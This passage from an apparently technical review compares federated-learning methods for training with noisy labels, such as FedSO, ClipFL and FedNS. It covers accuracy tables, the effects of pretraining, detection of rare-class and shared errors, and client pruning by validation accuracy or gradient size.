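| FedRG | 83.7 | 64.6 | 43.1 | 78.1 | 58.6 |
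| FedSO | 87.8 | 68.0 | 49.3 | 83.5 | 61.4 |

FedSO led on all five datasets, by 2.8 to 6.2 points. The clients were all about equally noisy, and FedNed's detector never flagged any of them, so FedNed ran as FedAvg throughout.

FedRN, which filters samples by loss, beat FedAvg on all five datasets, although it had done badly in FNBench. Part of the difference may be that all clients take part in every round in these experiments, which keeps the neighbours' models up to date.

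Confident Learning shows that held-out predictions alone are not enough to judge labels. It kept only 30% of the CIFAR-100 labels, although 60% were correct, and its accuracy fell to 22.2%.

### Pretraining and extra rounds

FedSO starts from a network pretrained on the clients' images, while most of the baselines keep the starting point of their original papers. Peng and colleagues therefore reran six of them from FedSO's pretrained network, with these accuracies (%):

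| Method | CIFAR-10, original start | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, original start | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCV | 72.9 | 86.2 | 42.4 | 62.2 |
| Confident Learning | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| FedCorr | 76.0 | 75.0 | 51.8 | 56.1 |
| FedNoRo | 66.9 | 73.2 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| FedELC | 76.5 | 74.7 | 39.5 | 49.0 |
| symmetric cross-entropy | 81.8 | 82.1 | 54.6 | 62.4 |

Pretraining raised INCV's score on CIFAR-10 by 13 points, which cut FedSO's lead from 4.1 points to 1.6. Like FedSO, INCV judges labels with models that did not train on them, so its improvement supports the general idea behind FedSO but not its specific formula. On CIFAR-100, FedSO's lead stayed at 3.5 points because FedRG, which already includes pretraining, remained the closest competitor.

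The extra stages also take time. On CIFAR-10, FedSO needs 100 rounds of pretraining and 120 for the two teachers before the student's 200 rounds. Peng and colleagues trained the baselines for 200 rounds too, so FedSO used about twice as many rounds in total as a baseline without pretraining. Teachers trained for 20 rounds each worked just as well, which would save 80 rounds.

Each teacher trains on only about 45% of the data, since the clients also set some aside for calibration. Even so, with 100 clients, when one CIFAR-10 client had only 116 images, the trust scores still had an AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.977 for 20 clients. FedSO's accuracy was 83.8%, 2 percentage points above FedRG's.

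The client keeps its labels, matrices and individual trust values private, but it sends its average prediction, from which the server can roughly estimate the client's class mix.

### Rare classes, unfamiliar images and shared errors

Out-of-fold scoring deals with memorisation, but a correct label from a rare class can still look wrong. On CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues examined labels that were less than half as common on a client as in the whole federation. FedSO rejected 32.5% of the correct ones, and this fell to 14.3% when the researchers replaced the client's class frequencies with shared frequencies. On the brain scans, FedSO found 5.2% of the cases in the rarest class and FedRG found 9.6%, although FedSO had higher recall in the other four classes.

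Sharing class frequencies across clients lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.977 to 0.922, while sharing the transition matrix lowered it only to 0.971. The simulation may have made each client's class frequencies more useful than they would be in practice, because it could change a label to any class, including those the client lacked. On CIFAR-100, 81% of the locally rare labels were wrong. Rarity would be a weaker sign of error if errors stayed within a client's own classes. Peng and colleagues did not run FedSO in Wen and colleagues' localized setting.

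The formula assumes that images of one class look alike on every client. A hospital with an unusual scanner would break this assumption, since the teachers might give low probabilities to all its correct labels. The formula also assumes that labelling errors depend only on the class, although real annotators make more errors on unclear images. Peng and colleagues list both problems as future work.

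Errors that many clients share are harder to detect because the teachers learn them too. With human errors, the out-of-fold teachers predicted 13.0% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10N and 12.4% in CIFAR-100N, and the AUC fell to 0.944 and 0.889 respectively. In a CIFAR-10 simulation where all clients drew their errors from the same list of confusions, the teachers predicted 11.2% of the wrong labels, up from 4.7%, but the student's accuracy fell by only half a point.

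### Validation accuracy and gradient norms

Two simpler methods judge whole clients without using their losses on individual labels. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (Morafah, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes ClipFL, in which the server has a correctly labelled validation set. Ten of 100 clients train in each round. The server averages the five models that are most accurate on the validation set and gives each of the other five clients a penalty point. After 80 rounds, it permanently removes the 50 clients with the most points.

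In the ClipFL tests, half of the clients had wrong labels, so guessing would have given a precision of 50%. ClipFL's precision was 88% to 98% on even splits and 66% to 94% on uneven splits with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, depending on the dataset, noise rate and training algorithm. Morafah and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong labels being hard to tell from an uneven class mix. Errors could also arise because some clients train more often and so have more chances to collect points. A noisy client that trains four times can have at most four points, while a clean client that trains 12 times may have five. Pruning also discards the correct labels on noisy clients, and when those clients had noise rates below 30%, plain FedAvg did better than ClipFL.

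Li, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, look for clients whose images are correctly labelled but damaged, for example by blurring. In their method, FedNS, each client measures the size of its gradients in the first round of training. The server divides the clients into two clusters and gives less weight to the cluster with smaller gradients. On evenly split CIFAR-10, with all images damaged on 15 of 20 clients, FedNS classified every client correctly when it computed gradients on batches of 16 or 32 images.

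Li and colleagues also tested FedNS on CIFAR-10N, where it raised FedAvg's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.9% on an even split. An even split makes all clients about equally noisy, so FedNS had no clean group to find. The gain may come from the new weights, because FedNS doubles the updates of one cluster and shrinks those of the other, which also changes how far the global model moves in each round.
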